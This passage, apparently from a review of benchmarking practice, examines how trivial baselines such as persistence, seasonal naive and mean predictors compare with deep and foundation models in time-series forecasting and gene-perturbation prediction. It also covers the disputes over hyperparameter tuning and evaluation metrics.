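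Repeat's errors on Exchange-Rate grow with forecast length roughly as they would for a random walk. In a random walk whose steps have equal variance, the expected squared error h steps ahead is proportional to h, so the average squared error over a forecast should grow in proportion to its length. Going from 96 steps to 192 and 336 should multiply it by about 2 and 3.5. The actual errors were 0.081, 0.167 and 0.305, increases by factors of 2.1 and 3.8 over the 96-step error.

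At 720 steps, Repeat's error rose to 0.823, about ten times the first figure instead of the expected seven and a half, and DLinear did clearly better, with an error of 0.643. DLinear may have picked up a slow trend. But a few long currency swings could also produce a gap of that size by luck, because the whole dataset has only 7,588 days, enough for about ten separate stretches of 720 days, and the test data contain far fewer.

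### Choosing a trivial predictor that suits the data

Repeat did badly on Electricity, with an error of 1.588 against 0.193 for FEDformer. This gives FEDformer a high skill of 0.88 relative to Repeat, but much of that comes from using Repeat as the trivial predictor.

Electricity use rises and falls every day around a fairly stable level. Suppose a series fluctuates around a fixed average with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between values h steps apart. The expected squared errors of the two obvious trivial predictors are

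always forecasting the average: σ²

repeating the last value: 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Repeating the last value is more accurate than forecasting the series average only if ρ, the correlation between the last value and the future one, is above 0.5. If ρ is zero, its mean squared error is twice as large, because the chance variation in the repeated value adds to that in the future one. A customer's electricity use at three in the morning is a poor guide to their use at six in the evening. On the Electricity dataset, the error from repeating the last value hardly grew with the horizon, from 1.588 at 96 steps to 1.647 at 720, as one would expect when a series keeps returning to the same levels.

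These benchmarks rescale each series so that the training data have mean 0 and variance 1. If the test data resembled the training data, always forecasting the training average would therefore give a mean squared error of about 1 on Electricity, much better than Repeat.

A stronger trivial predictor for such data is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last complete cycle. It would forecast next Tuesday's electricity use at six o'clock by copying last Tuesday's. For a cycle of m steps,

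forecast for time t + h = value at time t + h − km

where k is the smallest whole number for which km is at least h, so that the copied value is already known. The expected error again follows the formula for persistence, with ρ now standing for the correlation between values km steps apart. On hourly data with a strong weekly pattern, that correlation can be high even when the correlation between morning and evening is low. MASE has a seasonal version for the same reason, with the seasonal naive error on the training data as the denominator.

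Zeng and colleagues did not include a seasonal naive forecast, so their results don't show how much better the Transformers were on Electricity and Traffic than a rule that copies last week. The linear models give a partial answer, because the table W can reproduce both persistence and the seasonal naive forecast, and training can improve on both. A weight of 1 on the last value and 0 on the rest gives persistence, and putting the 1 on the value from a week earlier instead gives the seasonal naive forecast.

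Zeng and colleagues also tested whether the Transformers used the order of past values. They randomly shuffled each input sequence, which removed the information about which value came last. On Exchange-Rate, this raised the linear model's error by an average of 27% but changed the average errors of FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer by about 0.1% or less. In a series close to a random walk, the last value contains nearly all the information useful for forecasting, and these Transformers evidently made little use of it. At 96 steps, the linear model with shuffled inputs still had a lower error (0.133) than FEDformer with ordered inputs (0.161).

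Some Transformers did better on the same test with ETTh1, which has a clearer daily pattern. Shuffling raised FEDformer's error by 73% and Autoformer's by 57%, so both were using the order of the data there. Informer's error rose by only 2%.

### Input length as a hyperparameter

Zeng and colleagues gave the linear models the last 336 values as input and the Transformers only the last 96, and ran the Transformers with default hyperparameters. They used different lengths because, when they tried 12 input lengths between 24 and 720 steps, longer inputs helped the linear models a lot, while the Transformers stayed the same or got worse. The comparison still had a weakness, because a Transformer with a longer input may also need a different learning rate or a stronger penalty on large weights, and they didn't search for those.

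Another of their experiments shows how much the input length matters. They turned Informer into a linear model piece by piece, with 96 input values throughout. At the shortest horizon on Exchange-Rate, the error fell from 0.847 for the full Informer to 0.084 for the linear layer, far below FEDformer's 0.148. On ETTh1 it fell from 0.865 to 0.400, but FEDformer scored 0.376 with the same input length and also beat the linear layer at the other three horizons. The linear models therefore needed a longer input to win every comparison, but not to win on Exchange-Rate.

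With hourly data, an input of 96 values covers four days, so the model cannot use the value from the same hour a week earlier. An input of 336 values covers two weeks, which includes that value.

Other researchers later fixed the input at 96 steps for every model to make comparisons fair, although Zeng and colleagues had warned in 2022 that short inputs handicap their linear models. Using one input length for all models is the same mistake as giving every recommender an embedding size of 64. In *There are no Champions in Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) compared the errors that several papers reported for DLinear on the Weather data. The error was 0.195 or 0.196 with shared settings, and 0.176 with tuning that included the input length. In their own experiments, tuning reduced the error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168.

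Giving all models the same input length can also determine which of two complex models does better. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (2025) reports that, in one case, Crossformer, a Transformer, clearly beat TimeMixer with 96 input steps but did worse with 336.

When the goal is to choose a forecasting system, input length is a hyperparameter like any other, and the person running the comparison should choose it separately for each model on validation data. Somebody choosing a system normally has years of past data and can give each model as much as it can use. A model with a longer input does have more information, so the comparison is no longer between methods alone. That matters if the question is how much a model can extract from four days of data.

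### No consistent winner after tuning

Transformers have improved since 2022. *Time Series Forecasting Through the Lens of Dynamics* (Brachet, 2026) contrasts early transformers, which failed against the linear models, with more recent and successful ones such as PatchTST and iTransformer. PatchTST groups neighbouring time steps into patches, and iTransformer treats each whole series as one element and compares the series with each other.

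It is less clear that each new model improves on the last. *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (Brigato, Morand and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models on 14 datasets, training about 5,000 networks in the hyperparameter searches. No model was consistently best, and small changes to the experimental setup or the evaluation metric overturned the usual claims of progress.

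The detailed figures here come from the 2025 version of the study. Brigato and colleagues trained more than 3,500 networks for it, using hyperparameter searches of 40 trials. They tested five published models and iPatch, which they built by combining iTransformer and PatchTST to show how easily a new model can appear to be the best.

| Model (2025 version) | Average squared error | Average rank | Datasets on which DLinear beat it |
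|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.797 | 3.71 | – |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 3.50 | 6 of 14 |
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 3.71 | 6 of 14 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 3.57 | 6 of 14 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 3.43 | 7 of 14 |
| iPatch | 0.604 | 3.07 | 7 of 14 |

iTransformer has the lowest average error but ties with DLinear for the worst average rank. TimeMixer's average error is absurdly high, presumably because it failed badly on one or two datasets, yet its average rank is better than iTransformer's. DLinear, the simple baseline, won on six or seven of the 14 datasets against every one of its more complex rivals.

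In the 2025 results, removing either the MotorImagery dataset or one of the forecast horizons changed which model ranked first. MotorImagery strongly influenced the averages because it was one of only two datasets on which the models differed substantially.

In the results from Zeng and colleagues, which of two models has the lower average error can depend on the datasets and horizons included. At the shortest horizon, NLinear has an average error of 0.403 over all nine datasets and DLinear 0.461. Without ILI, DLinear is slightly better, at 0.242 against 0.243. Errors on ILI are many times larger than on the other datasets, so a model that does well there can have the lower average even if it does slightly worse almost everywhere else. Horizons can have the same effect. On ETTh2, DLinear has a lower average error than FEDformer over the four horizons, at 0.431 against 0.434, but without the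 96-step forecasts FEDformer is better, at 0.463 against 0.479.

Average ranks prevent one dataset from dominating the comparison, and iPatch has the best average rank. Brigato and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the models' average ranks differed by more than chance. The p-value was 0.95, so the ranks were about as similar as one would expect if the models were equally good. With only 14 datasets, the test could miss a modest difference, and ranks ignore the size of each win, but the result doesn't support calling any model the best.

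Brigato and colleagues make one positive claim, that iPatch beats iTransformer, but the evidence for it is weak. iPatch won on 11 of the 14 datasets, for which they report a p-value of 0.05. An exact two-sided calculation gives about 0.057, and because the six models form 15 pairs, chance alone would produce roughly one result this lopsided.

The study also contradicts earlier advice to use linear models for data without clear patterns, such as exchange rates. The researchers who gave that advice had left PatchTST out of their analysis. Brigato and colleagues tuned every model, and PatchTST beat DLinear on exchange rates. They did not report a persistence forecast, however, so the result doesn't show whether either model could beat repeating the last value. Zeng and colleagues had included that forecast, but they compared it with untuned Transformers.

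These questions remain unsettled. In the position paper *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, Moretti, Marisca and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which researchers report the best results for each new design until a newer one displaces it. They add that different studies have reached contradictory findings and that simple models often match complex ones.

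### Share prices with a persistence check

*A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (Sitaula and Opitz, 2026) compares its models with repeating the last value, a check that many other papers omit. The models forecast the next day's closing level of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Sitaula and Opitz trained the models on data from 2006 to September 2021 and tested them on the 966 trading days up to July 2025. The inputs were the latest closing level, five economic indicators such as the unemployment rate, and three measures that traders calculate from past prices.

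They tuned 24 recurrent neural network designs, which process a sequence one step at a time, and trained each 30 times from different random starting points. They also fitted five kinds of linear regression. Errors are root mean squared errors in index points.

| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| Persistence | 53.16 |
| Best recurrent network (average of 30 runs) | 53.97 |
| Best LSTM, a recurrent network with a longer memory (average of 30 runs) | 54.06 |
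| Best linear regression | 54.63 |

No model beat persistence, and the neural networks only matched it. A researcher who had compared only the networks and the regressions could have correctly reported that the networks were more accurate. The 0.997 correlation between forecasts and actual levels would also have looked impressive, but persistence has the same correlation because today's index level is always close to yesterday's.

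Sitaula and Opitz list three practices that make such models look better than they are, including leaving out the persistence baseline and reporting the best of many training runs. Reporting the best run benefits from luck, just as picking the best of n settings does. Across 180 runs of their single-layer recurrent networks, the lowest error was 52.99, just below that of persistence, but every design's average error was at least three points higher than that of persistence.

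The third practice has a much larger effect. Some researchers smooth the price series before training and then test their models against the smoothed prices too. Smoothing removes unpredictable day-to-day jumps, usually by blending each day's price with later ones. Sitaula and Opitz estimate that this can lower the reported error by 10 to 20 points. Together with picking the best run, it can turn a properly measured error of about 55 into a published one of about 34. Comparing that 34 with a persistence error of 53 on the real prices would be just as misleading. Persistence also does better on a smoothed series, so a fair comparison has to test both forecasts against the same prices.

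The gap between persistence and the best networks is small. When Sitaula and Opitz averaged the forecasts of ten networks, the error fell to 53.71, which was not significantly different from persistence's error (p = 0.25). This result doesn't establish that the networks are worse, but it does show that about 16 years of training data and eight extra inputs produced no detectable improvement over repeating yesterday's price.

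### Why flexible models do worse than tie

Andreoletti offers an explanation of why a flexible model often does worse than persistence, even though it could in theory learn to repeat the last value and tie. Suppose a model is so flexible that it memorises its training data. Given a new stretch of prices, it finds the most similar stretch in the training data and forecasts whatever happened next. If prices follow a random walk, what happened next was noise, unrelated to the noise to come. The model's expected squared error is then the variance of the difference between two unrelated random moves, which is at least 2σ² per step, where σ² is the average variance of the moves being forecast. Persistence has an expected squared error of only σ².

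Andreoletti compares this memorising model with a linear one that multiplies the last value by a single learned number. The linear model has only one number to estimate, so its extra error shrinks towards zero as the training data grow, while the memorising model's factor of two remains.

For a practical test, Andreoletti used the euro-dollar exchange rate, recorded every 30 seconds on 1,159 afternoons. PatchTST's average squared error was 1.71 times that of the one-number linear model, and it did worse on about 92% of the test afternoons. In preliminary experiments, enlarging the network widened the gap.

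The proof covers a model that copies its nearest neighbour, but a trained Transformer doesn't necessarily behave that way. Stopping training early or penalising large weights can prevent memorisation, and PatchTST ran in a standard configuration with only 811 training examples. More tuning might well have brought it closer to the linear model, but by the algebra for random walks, even perfect tuning could at best have produced a tie.

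The argument also applies only to forecasts of the average. The size of price swings is much more predictable than their direction, but predicting the size does not lower a model's squared error. Andreoletti suggests that models that forecast the probabilities of a range of outcomes may still be useful in finance. The argument is not evidence against complex models for electricity, traffic or weather, where past data contain a real pattern to learn.

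### Pretrained models against the naive methods

The best recent evidence that complex models can beat naive forecasts comes from pretrained forecasting models. These are trained once on a large collection of series from many fields and can then forecast new series without further training. Their results on old benchmarks are doubtful, because the training collection may already include the test data.

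*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests models on public data collected as they appear, including river levels, air quality, bike-share availability, Wikipedia page views and cryptocurrency prices. Each model has to submit its forecast before the outcome exists. Wen and colleagues compared eight pretrained models with four classical methods over about a month in 2026, and reported results for the ten of their 17 datasets that had no gaps.

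The table shows each method's average rank among the 12, so lower is better. Root mean squared error gives heavy weight to large misses, while percentage error measures each miss relative to the actual value.

| Method | Rank by root mean squared error | Rank by percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-2.5 (pretrained) | 3.30 | 3.85 |
| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 3.80 | 4.90 |
| TiRex (pretrained) | 4.00 | 4.30 |
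| Moirai-2.0 (pretrained) | 4.70 | 3.70 |
| TabPFN-TS (pretrained) | 5.80 | 5.10 |
| Sundial (pretrained) | 6.40 | 6.45 |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained) | 7.10 | 6.15 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 |
| Moving average | 7.75 | 9.65 |
| Exponential smoothing | 8.00 | 9.80 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.35 |
| Toto-1.0 (pretrained) | 10.70 | 5.05 |

Seven of the eight pretrained models ranked above every classical method on both measures, without training on these datasets. This is a harder test than outperforming an untuned model on a familiar benchmark, because nobody could have tuned a model on test data that did not exist yet.

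The exception was Toto-1.0, which ranked below the seasonal naive forecast on root mean squared error but well above it on percentage error, and second among all methods on a measure of how good its predicted probabilities were. Wen and colleagues found that its accuracy fluctuated widely over time. A few very large errors would explain its poor result on root mean squared error, which is the most sensitive of the three measures to such errors.

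The order among the pretrained models is much less certain than their lead over the naive methods. Chronos-2 ranked first on three established benchmarks for the quality of its probabilistic forecasts, but towards the bottom of the pretrained models on the live data. A different model ranked first in each of four consecutive weekly rankings. Ranks also don't show the size of each win, so a model could rank well above the seasonal naive forecast by being only slightly more accurate on most datasets.

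Wen and colleagues did not include a persistence forecast, which would be the natural baseline for the cryptocurrency prices. Two of their classical methods partly make up for this. Exponential smoothing, which gives recent values more weight than old ones, becomes persistence when all the weight falls on the latest value. ARIMA, a standard statistical model of how a series depends on its own past, also includes the random walk as a special case. The seven successful models outranked both methods across the ten datasets, but these overall ranks don't show whether any of them could predict cryptocurrency prices better than repeating the last price.

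## Gene perturbation: foundation models against the average response

Cells react to many different genetic changes in partly the same way, so a model that makes the same prediction whichever gene researchers change can be hard to beat. In 2025 several research groups reported that large neural networks built for this task did not reliably beat it. Other researchers replied that the measures of accuracy were to blame.

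### Predicting the effect of changing a gene

A cell copies its active genes into RNA, and a gene's expression is the amount of RNA from that gene. Biologists can use a gene-editing technique called CRISPR to turn a chosen gene's expression down or up, which is called a perturbation. They then measure the expression of thousands of genes in many individual cells and average each gene's expression over the cells that received the same perturbation. A model has to predict these averages for a gene, or a pair of genes, whose perturbation is not in its training data.

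Many drugs block a single protein, and turning down the gene for that protein roughly imitates such a drug. Drug companies would like to know the effect of turning down each gene, but the experiments are slow and expensive. The approximately 20,000 human genes also form about 200 million pairs, far too many to test. Wong, Hill and Moccia, who work at the drug company Pfizer, see computer predictions as a cheap way to generate hypotheses to test (*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, 2025).

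Much of the recent excitement is about foundation models, neural networks trained on a large, general dataset and then adapted to particular tasks. scGPT and scFoundation, for example, were trained on data from millions of single cells. Their developers hoped that the models would learn how genes depend on each other and could then predict what happens when one changes. An earlier network, GEARS, relies instead on a database of known gene functions.

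### Seven networks against adding and averaging

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested five foundation models (scGPT, scFoundation, scBERT, Geneformer and UCE) and two other deep networks (GEARS and CPA). Their first test used data from an experiment that increased the expression of 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes in a leukaemia cell line. The networks trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of perturbing the other 62 pairs. The researchers repeated this with five random splits of the pairs.

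They compared the networks with two trivial rules. If y₀ is a gene's expression in untreated control cells, and y_A and y_B are its expression when researchers perturb gene A or gene B alone, the predictions for perturbing both are

no change: y₀

additive: y_A + y_B − y₀

Expression values are on a logarithmic scale, so adding two changes multiplies their ratios. Suppose a gene has a control value of 4 on a scale where each unit is a doubling. Perturbing A raises it to 5, twice the control amount, and perturbing B raises it to 6, four times the control amount. The additive rule predicts 5 + 6 − 4 = 7, or eight times the control amount. A measured value of 6.2 would mean the effects partly cancel, which biologists call buffering. A value of 7.9 would mean they reinforce each other, which is called synergy.

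Neither rule used any data on pairs, but all seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive rule. The main measure of error was the distance between predicted and actual expression over the 1,000 most highly expressed genes. Other measures and other sets of genes gave the same overall result.

The additive rule cannot predict buffering or synergy. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of a measured gene and a perturbed pair, and none of the networks detected them better than the "no change" rule did. The "no change" rule implies that every expected effect disappears, so it predicts strong buffering wherever the additive rule predicts a large change. This is a decent guess because buffering was about four times as common as synergy. The networks also predicted mostly buffering, and when they did predict synergy they were seldom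 right.

For single genes that were missing from the training data, the researchers used three other datasets, in which CRISPR had turned genes down. The additive rule doesn't apply here. The trivial predictor is a mean baseline, which returns each gene's average expression across all the training perturbations. They also built a simple linear model:

predicted expression = G W Pᵀ + b

Here b is the mean baseline. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, and P does the same for each perturbed gene. Both come from principal component analysis, which condenses many correlated measurements into a few. W is a ten-by-ten matrix of fitted weights. The model can handle a new perturbation because the perturbed gene is usually also measured, so G already describes it. If W is all zeros, the prediction is the mean baseline.

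None of the deep networks in this test consistently beat either the mean baseline or the linear model. The test excluded CPA because it isn't designed for unseen perturbations, and scFoundation because the datasets lacked most of the genes it needs. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then took the descriptions of genes that scGPT and scFoundation had learned and used them as G in the linear model. This model beat the mean baseline but didn't consistently beat the linear model that had learned everything from the training data. Only a linear model whose P came from perturbation experiments on a different cell line consistently beat all the other methods. Perturbation data evidently helped more than data on millions of unperturbed cells.

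The original papers reported such good results partly because they chose baselines that were easy to beat. The papers on GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation compared their models with GEARS, CPA and a linear model. CPA did particularly badly on pairs. The linear model in the scGPT paper appears to have been set up to predict no change for any unseen perturbation. That is a weaker rule than the mean baseline, because perturbed cells tend to differ from control cells in similar ways.

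### Were the networks undertuned?

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues ran the networks with default settings as far as possible. This may have understated the networks' performance, since poor defaults made good methods look weak in the classification software described earlier.

The default hyperparameters are less worrying here for two reasons. The GEARS, scGPT and scFoundation papers had already used the test datasets, so the defaults should suit them reasonably well. The baselines also had no tuning advantage, since the additive rule and the mean baseline have nothing to tune and the linear model used the same settings on every dataset.

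The researchers also asked every model's developers to review the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA's results worse, so the paper reports the original version. For UCE, the researchers filled in the perturbed genes' true values from the test data, which could only have helped it. These precautions protect against running a model incorrectly, but they don't replace a search for better settings, because a developer can't tell from reading a script whether another learning rate would have worked better. A three-day training limit also allowed scFoundation only five passes through the data. scBERT, Geneformer and UCE were not designed for this task and needed an extra linear layer to produce predictions, so their failure is weak evidence about the other models.

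The study therefore gives good evidence about the results a biologist would get by downloading these models and following the instructions, but weaker evidence about what the models could achieve with careful tuning.

### A shared response inflates the correlation

Wong and colleagues got results similar to those of Ahlmann-Eltze's group, using a measure that scGPT's developers had recommended. The measure, often called Pearson delta, is the correlation across genes between the predicted and actual changes from control. On three datasets, the mean baseline scored on average 0.07 higher than GEARS and 0.10 higher than scGPT, again with default settings.

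An invented example shows how a mean baseline can score so well. Suppose that perturbations on average change four genes by +3, −3, 0 and 0 relative to control, and that one particular perturbation changes them by +3, −3, +1 and −1. The mean baseline misses the +1 and −1 that are specific to this perturbation, but its Pearson delta is still 0.95 because the shared changes are much larger.

In *Systema*, Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) call these shared changes systematic variation and measured them in ten datasets. For each perturbation, they compared the direction of its effect with that of the average effect. The two agreed closely in the datasets that researchers had most often used for testing. One reason is that biologists had chosen to perturb related genes, such as those involved in cell growth, so similar effects were to be expected.

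Another reason is that cells may respond similarly to many kinds of damage. In the retinal cell line RPE1, 46% of perturbed cells were in the resting and growth phase before DNA copying, compared with 25% of control cells. Viñas Torné and colleagues attribute this to perturbations that damaged the cells' chromosomes and triggered a protective halt in cell division. K562 leukaemia cells, which lack the protein p53 that helps trigger this halt, showed a much smaller difference.

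The mean baseline beat CPA, GEARS and scGPT on Pearson delta for unseen single genes in all ten datasets. Viñas Torné and colleagues concluded that the measure inflated every method's score. They proposed comparing each prediction with the average perturbed cell instead of the control cell, which removes the changes that perturbations share. In the example above, the actual changes become 0, 0, +1 and −1, and the mean baseline predicts zero for all four. On this stricter measure, some methods partly recovered the effects of perturbing groups of related genes, but predicting unseen perturbations was substantially harder than it had appeared from the usual scores.

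Data selection also matters. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a rule that predicts whether a gene will change, and in which direction, by giving that gene's most common answer. The rule was right 62–80% of the time on curated benchmarks but did far worse on the full, unfiltered data.

### An average is right about most genes

Correlation with the shared response cannot fully explain the mean baseline's strong performance, because the baseline also did well on plain squared error. *Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to what it calls signal dilution. Most perturbations clearly change only a few genes, and the average response is about right for the rest.

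Suppose a perturbation moves five genes out of 1,000 by 2 units from their average and leaves the others at their average. The mean baseline has an average squared error of 5 × 2² / 1,000 = 0.02. A model that is off by 0.2 on every gene has an error of 0.04, twice as large, even though it predicts the five changes to within 10%. On those five genes alone, the mean baseline's error is 4 and the model's is still 0.04.

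Measurement noise makes this worse. Mejia and colleagues randomly split the cells that had received one perturbation into halves and used the average of one half to predict the other. This "technical duplicate" amounts to repeating the experiment, so it should be about as good as any prediction can be. But on a large dataset with 32 cells in each half, it came last on unweighted squared error, behind both the mean baseline and the control average.

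A little algebra shows how that can happen. Let d be the true difference between a gene's expression under this perturbation and its average over all perturbations, and let v be the variance of the noise in each half's average. If the overall average has negligible noise, the expected squared errors are

mean baseline: d² + v

technical duplicate: 2v

The mean baseline has the lower squared error for every gene with d² below v, which can easily be most genes. *Bias-variance analysis*, a supplement to a *Genome Biology* article, likewise reports that a model with no perturbation effect can have a lower squared error than the true model.

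Mejia and colleagues proposed four changes. Researchers should measure effects relative to the average perturbed cell, much as in *Systema*. They should give more weight to the genes that a perturbation specifically affects. They should report the scores of the control average, the mean baseline and the technical duplicate, so that readers can see what counts as bad, uninformative and excellent. And they should train models on the weighted error as well. For one perturbation, this error is

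weighted error = Σ wᵢ (actual valueᵢ − predicted valueᵢ)²

To find the weight wᵢ for gene i, they calculate how clearly its expression differs between this perturbation and all the others (the absolute value of a t-statistic). They rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, square them to emphasize the differences, and divide each by their total.

Under this scheme, the mean baseline falls to about zero on a weighted version of R², where 1 is perfect. When Mejia and colleagues trained GEARS on the weighted error instead of plain squared error, with its other hyperparameters at their defaults, its median score for pairs of genes rose from −0.07 to 0.56, not far below the technical duplicate. The training error is also a setting chosen before training, and here it strongly affected whether the network found specific effects. Neither score is for GEARS with its original training error, which Mejia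 and colleagues treated as a separate case, so the two scores don't show how far the default GEARS falls short. *Needles in the Haystack*, a 2026 conference paper that makes the same argument, reports that weighted training also improved several other families of models, including on measures independent of the training error.

The results for unseen single genes were much weaker. Weighted training helped GEARS there too, but GEARS beat the mean baseline only when Mejia and colleagues restricted the test to the 5% of perturbations that changed the most genes. For gene pairs, they compared the retrained GEARS with the mean baseline but not with the additive rule, which had beaten GEARS in the study by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues.

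In October 2025, *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller et al., 2025) reported a larger test, covering 13 measures on 14 datasets. The test checked how well each measure separated a good prediction, built partly from duplicate data, from an uninformative one. Squared error and Pearson delta often did this poorly, while weighted and rank-based measures did it consistently. On the measures that separated the two well, deep networks beat the mean, control and linear baselines, and sometimes the additive rule.

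### Is the weighting fair to the mean?

Eric Kernfeld (2025), in *A recap of virtual cell releases circa June 2025*, pointed out that Mejia and colleagues weight genes by how far they lie from the mean baseline in the test data. Weighting genes by their distance from a prediction can make any prediction look bad, because the genes it gets most wrong count the most. Mejia and colleagues prove that the mean baseline can never score above zero on their weighted R².

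A low score for the mean baseline on this measure is therefore expected. The technical duplicate is a better argument for the weights, because a useful measure should rank a repeat of the experiment above an average that ignores the perturbation. But a measure that passes this test can still be unfair to predictions that fall between the two. The weights penalize a model that stays close to the average when its uncertainty is high almost as much as they penalize the mean baseline. They penalize false predictions of change only lightly, because the genes that didn't change carry little weight. Kernfeld's later notes, *Virtual Cell literature dump*, leave open whether this problem would reverse the main conclusions of Mejia, Miller and their colleagues.

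In their November 2025 slides, *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that systematic effects raise the mean baseline's Pearson delta. But they objected that measuring effects relative to the average perturbed cell is harder to interpret and leaves it unclear what a good baseline is. They also objected that scoring only the most strongly changed genes removes every negative example. They still preferred squared error on highly expressed genes, and suggested predicting outcomes that matter more directly, such as how fast cells multiply.

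### Better models, and more trouble with metrics

The best evidence that models can beat the mean comes from *Foundation Models Improve Perturbation Response Prediction* (Cole, Huizing and colleagues, 2026), which tested more than 600 models using unweighted squared distance as a main measure. On the dataset of gene pairs used in earlier studies, it too found no clear benefit from foundation models. But on a larger collection, with about 2,000 perturbations in each of four cell lines, the differences were clear and repeatable.

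In K562 cells, a method using the best single source of information about genes closed 77% of the gap between the mean baseline and the estimated experimental error. This is a skill of 0.77 with a repeat of the experiment as the reference, and Kernfeld's objection doesn't apply to it.

That was a simple nearest-neighbour method with good inputs, though. It described each gene by its place in a network of known protein interactions, and predicted the effect of perturbing it from the effects of perturbing the most similar genes. GEARS and several elaborate generative methods did no better. Descriptions of genes from scGPT, which was trained on data from cells, were less useful but still clearly beat a simple statistical summary of the control cells, while those from Geneformer ranked below the mean baseline. The best results came from a network that combined the descriptions from several foundation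 models. Cole and colleagues, who built it, work for GenBio AI, which develops some of the models in the comparison, although the company's descriptions of genes ranked below those based on protein interactions when used on their own.

Kernfeld, a self-described sceptic, had noticed a similar pattern in 2025. The network TxPert beat its baselines on unseen genes, but most of its advantage came from the same public database of protein interactions.

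A study of a related task suggests that adjusting an average can account for much of a network's success. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models*, predicted how an unseen type of cell would respond to a treatment already tested on other types. Applying the other types' average response to the new cells gave an R² of 0.81 on the most affected genes in one dataset. Multiplying that response by a single number, estimated from the new cells' untreated state, raised the R² to 0.87, which matched the neural network scGen. Their full method, which has no neural network, significantly beat scGen on eight of nine measures across four datasets. scGen dates from 2019, so these results are weaker evidence about the newest models. *SCALE* (2026), for example, reports a model that predicted the size of responses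 more accurately than two mean baselines.

*A Pitfall in the Evaluation of Gene Perturbation Models* (Panagopoulos, Omidi and colleagues, October 2026) reports a fault in a different kind of measure, which scores whether a model has identified the right genes. The evaluation software uses a significance test to decide which genes a model predicts will change. The test needs many cells, but many models produce only one average profile per perturbation, so the software copies that profile once for every real cell. The test then treats 100 copies as 100 independent measurements. When these are compared with 100 control cells, the test statistic is about 7.6 times as large as it would be with a single copy.

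As a result, 67% of the 621 million predictions tested counted as significant changes. Even a baseline that always predicts the average control cell had 69%. This mattered most for precision, the share of the predicted genes that really changed. When Panagopoulos and colleagues lengthened the list of genes from 50 to as many as 4,000, the method with the best precision changed in 86.7% of the comparisons.

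They therefore ranked the methods on short lists of 50 to 200 genes, where the fault has less effect. The table gives averages over six datasets, multiplied by 100. Overlap is the share of the most strongly changed genes that a method identified.

| Method | Squared error | Correlation | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with known gene functions | 12.68 | 54.77 | 7.19 |
| Random forest with scFoundation's gene descriptions | 11.77 | 51.92 | 7.10 |
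| Mean baseline | 12.40 | 48.92 | 6.65 |
| Linear regression with scFoundation's gene descriptions | 12.32 | 45.96 | 6.37 |
| GEARS | 16.53 | 45.21 | 6.33 |
| Linear model G W Pᵀ + b | 14.31 | 47.70 | 6.09 |
| Average control cell | 14.59 | 33.23 | 4.69 |
| LPM, a deep network | 25.14 | 26.70 | 4.42 |

The mean baseline came third on all three measures, well ahead of both deep networks. These measures focus on the genes that changed most, so signal dilution can't fully explain the baseline's success. The shared response may fully explain it, because the changes are relative to control cells. Panagopoulos and colleagues ran every method on default settings, which may have hurt the deep networks more than the random forests.

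Which model ranks best can also depend on the measure, even when all the models beat the mean. Bisht and Agarwal (2026), in *The Metric Picks the Winner*, predicted how a human immune cell line would respond to drugs whose core chemical structures were missing from the training data. They scored six methods with an error measure that gives less weight to highly variable genes, and then with the official error measure of a prediction contest, which uses the weights from Mejia and colleagues.

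| Method | First error (rank) | Contest error (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network | 0.1113 (2) | 0.4977 (1) |
| Deep network with data on similar drugs | 0.1123 (3) | 0.5008 (2) |
| Average of similar drugs | 0.1166 (6) | 0.5105 (3) |
| Linear regression on chemical properties | 0.1128 (4) | 0.5109 (4) |
| Linear regression on chemical structure | 0.1100 (1) | 0.5126 (5) |
| Mean baseline | 0.1155 (5) | 0.5390 (6) |

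Linear regression on chemical structure ranked first on the first error measure but fifth on the second, so anyone who had used only the first would have reported another win for a simple baseline. The two deep networks were near the top on both measures and the mean baseline was near the bottom. The rank correlation between the two orders is about +0.2, so Bisht and Agarwal exaggerate when they write that the measures rank the methods almost in reverse. The regression may have fallen because its predictions stay close to the average, which the contest's weights penalize.

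### How to read a loss to the mean

A mean baseline makes the same prediction for every gene, so it cannot help anyone choose which gene to target. Wong and colleagues measured whether the prediction for a perturbation resembles the actual result more closely than the predictions for other perturbations do. The mean baseline can do no better than chance on this measure. A model could therefore have a higher squared error than the mean baseline and still be more useful for choosing drug targets, but its developers would have to demonstrate that on a measure of this kind.

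Losing to the mean reveals a fault in the model only if a repeat of the experiment would have beaten the mean. If the repeat also loses, as it did on unweighted error in the dataset with 32 cells per half, the test cannot distinguish a good model from a bad one. If the repeat wins easily, as in the K562 data that Cole and colleagues used, the losing model failed to learn signal that the data contained beyond the mean.

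The criticism of the metrics also applies to the claims that started the dispute. The developers of scGPT had recommended Pearson delta, and high scores on it helped support the claim that foundation models could predict the effects of unseen perturbations. If an average that ignores the perturbation can score just as well, those scores were not good evidence that the models had learned what each gene does.

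## Language-model optimizers: speedups over a poorly tuned AdamW

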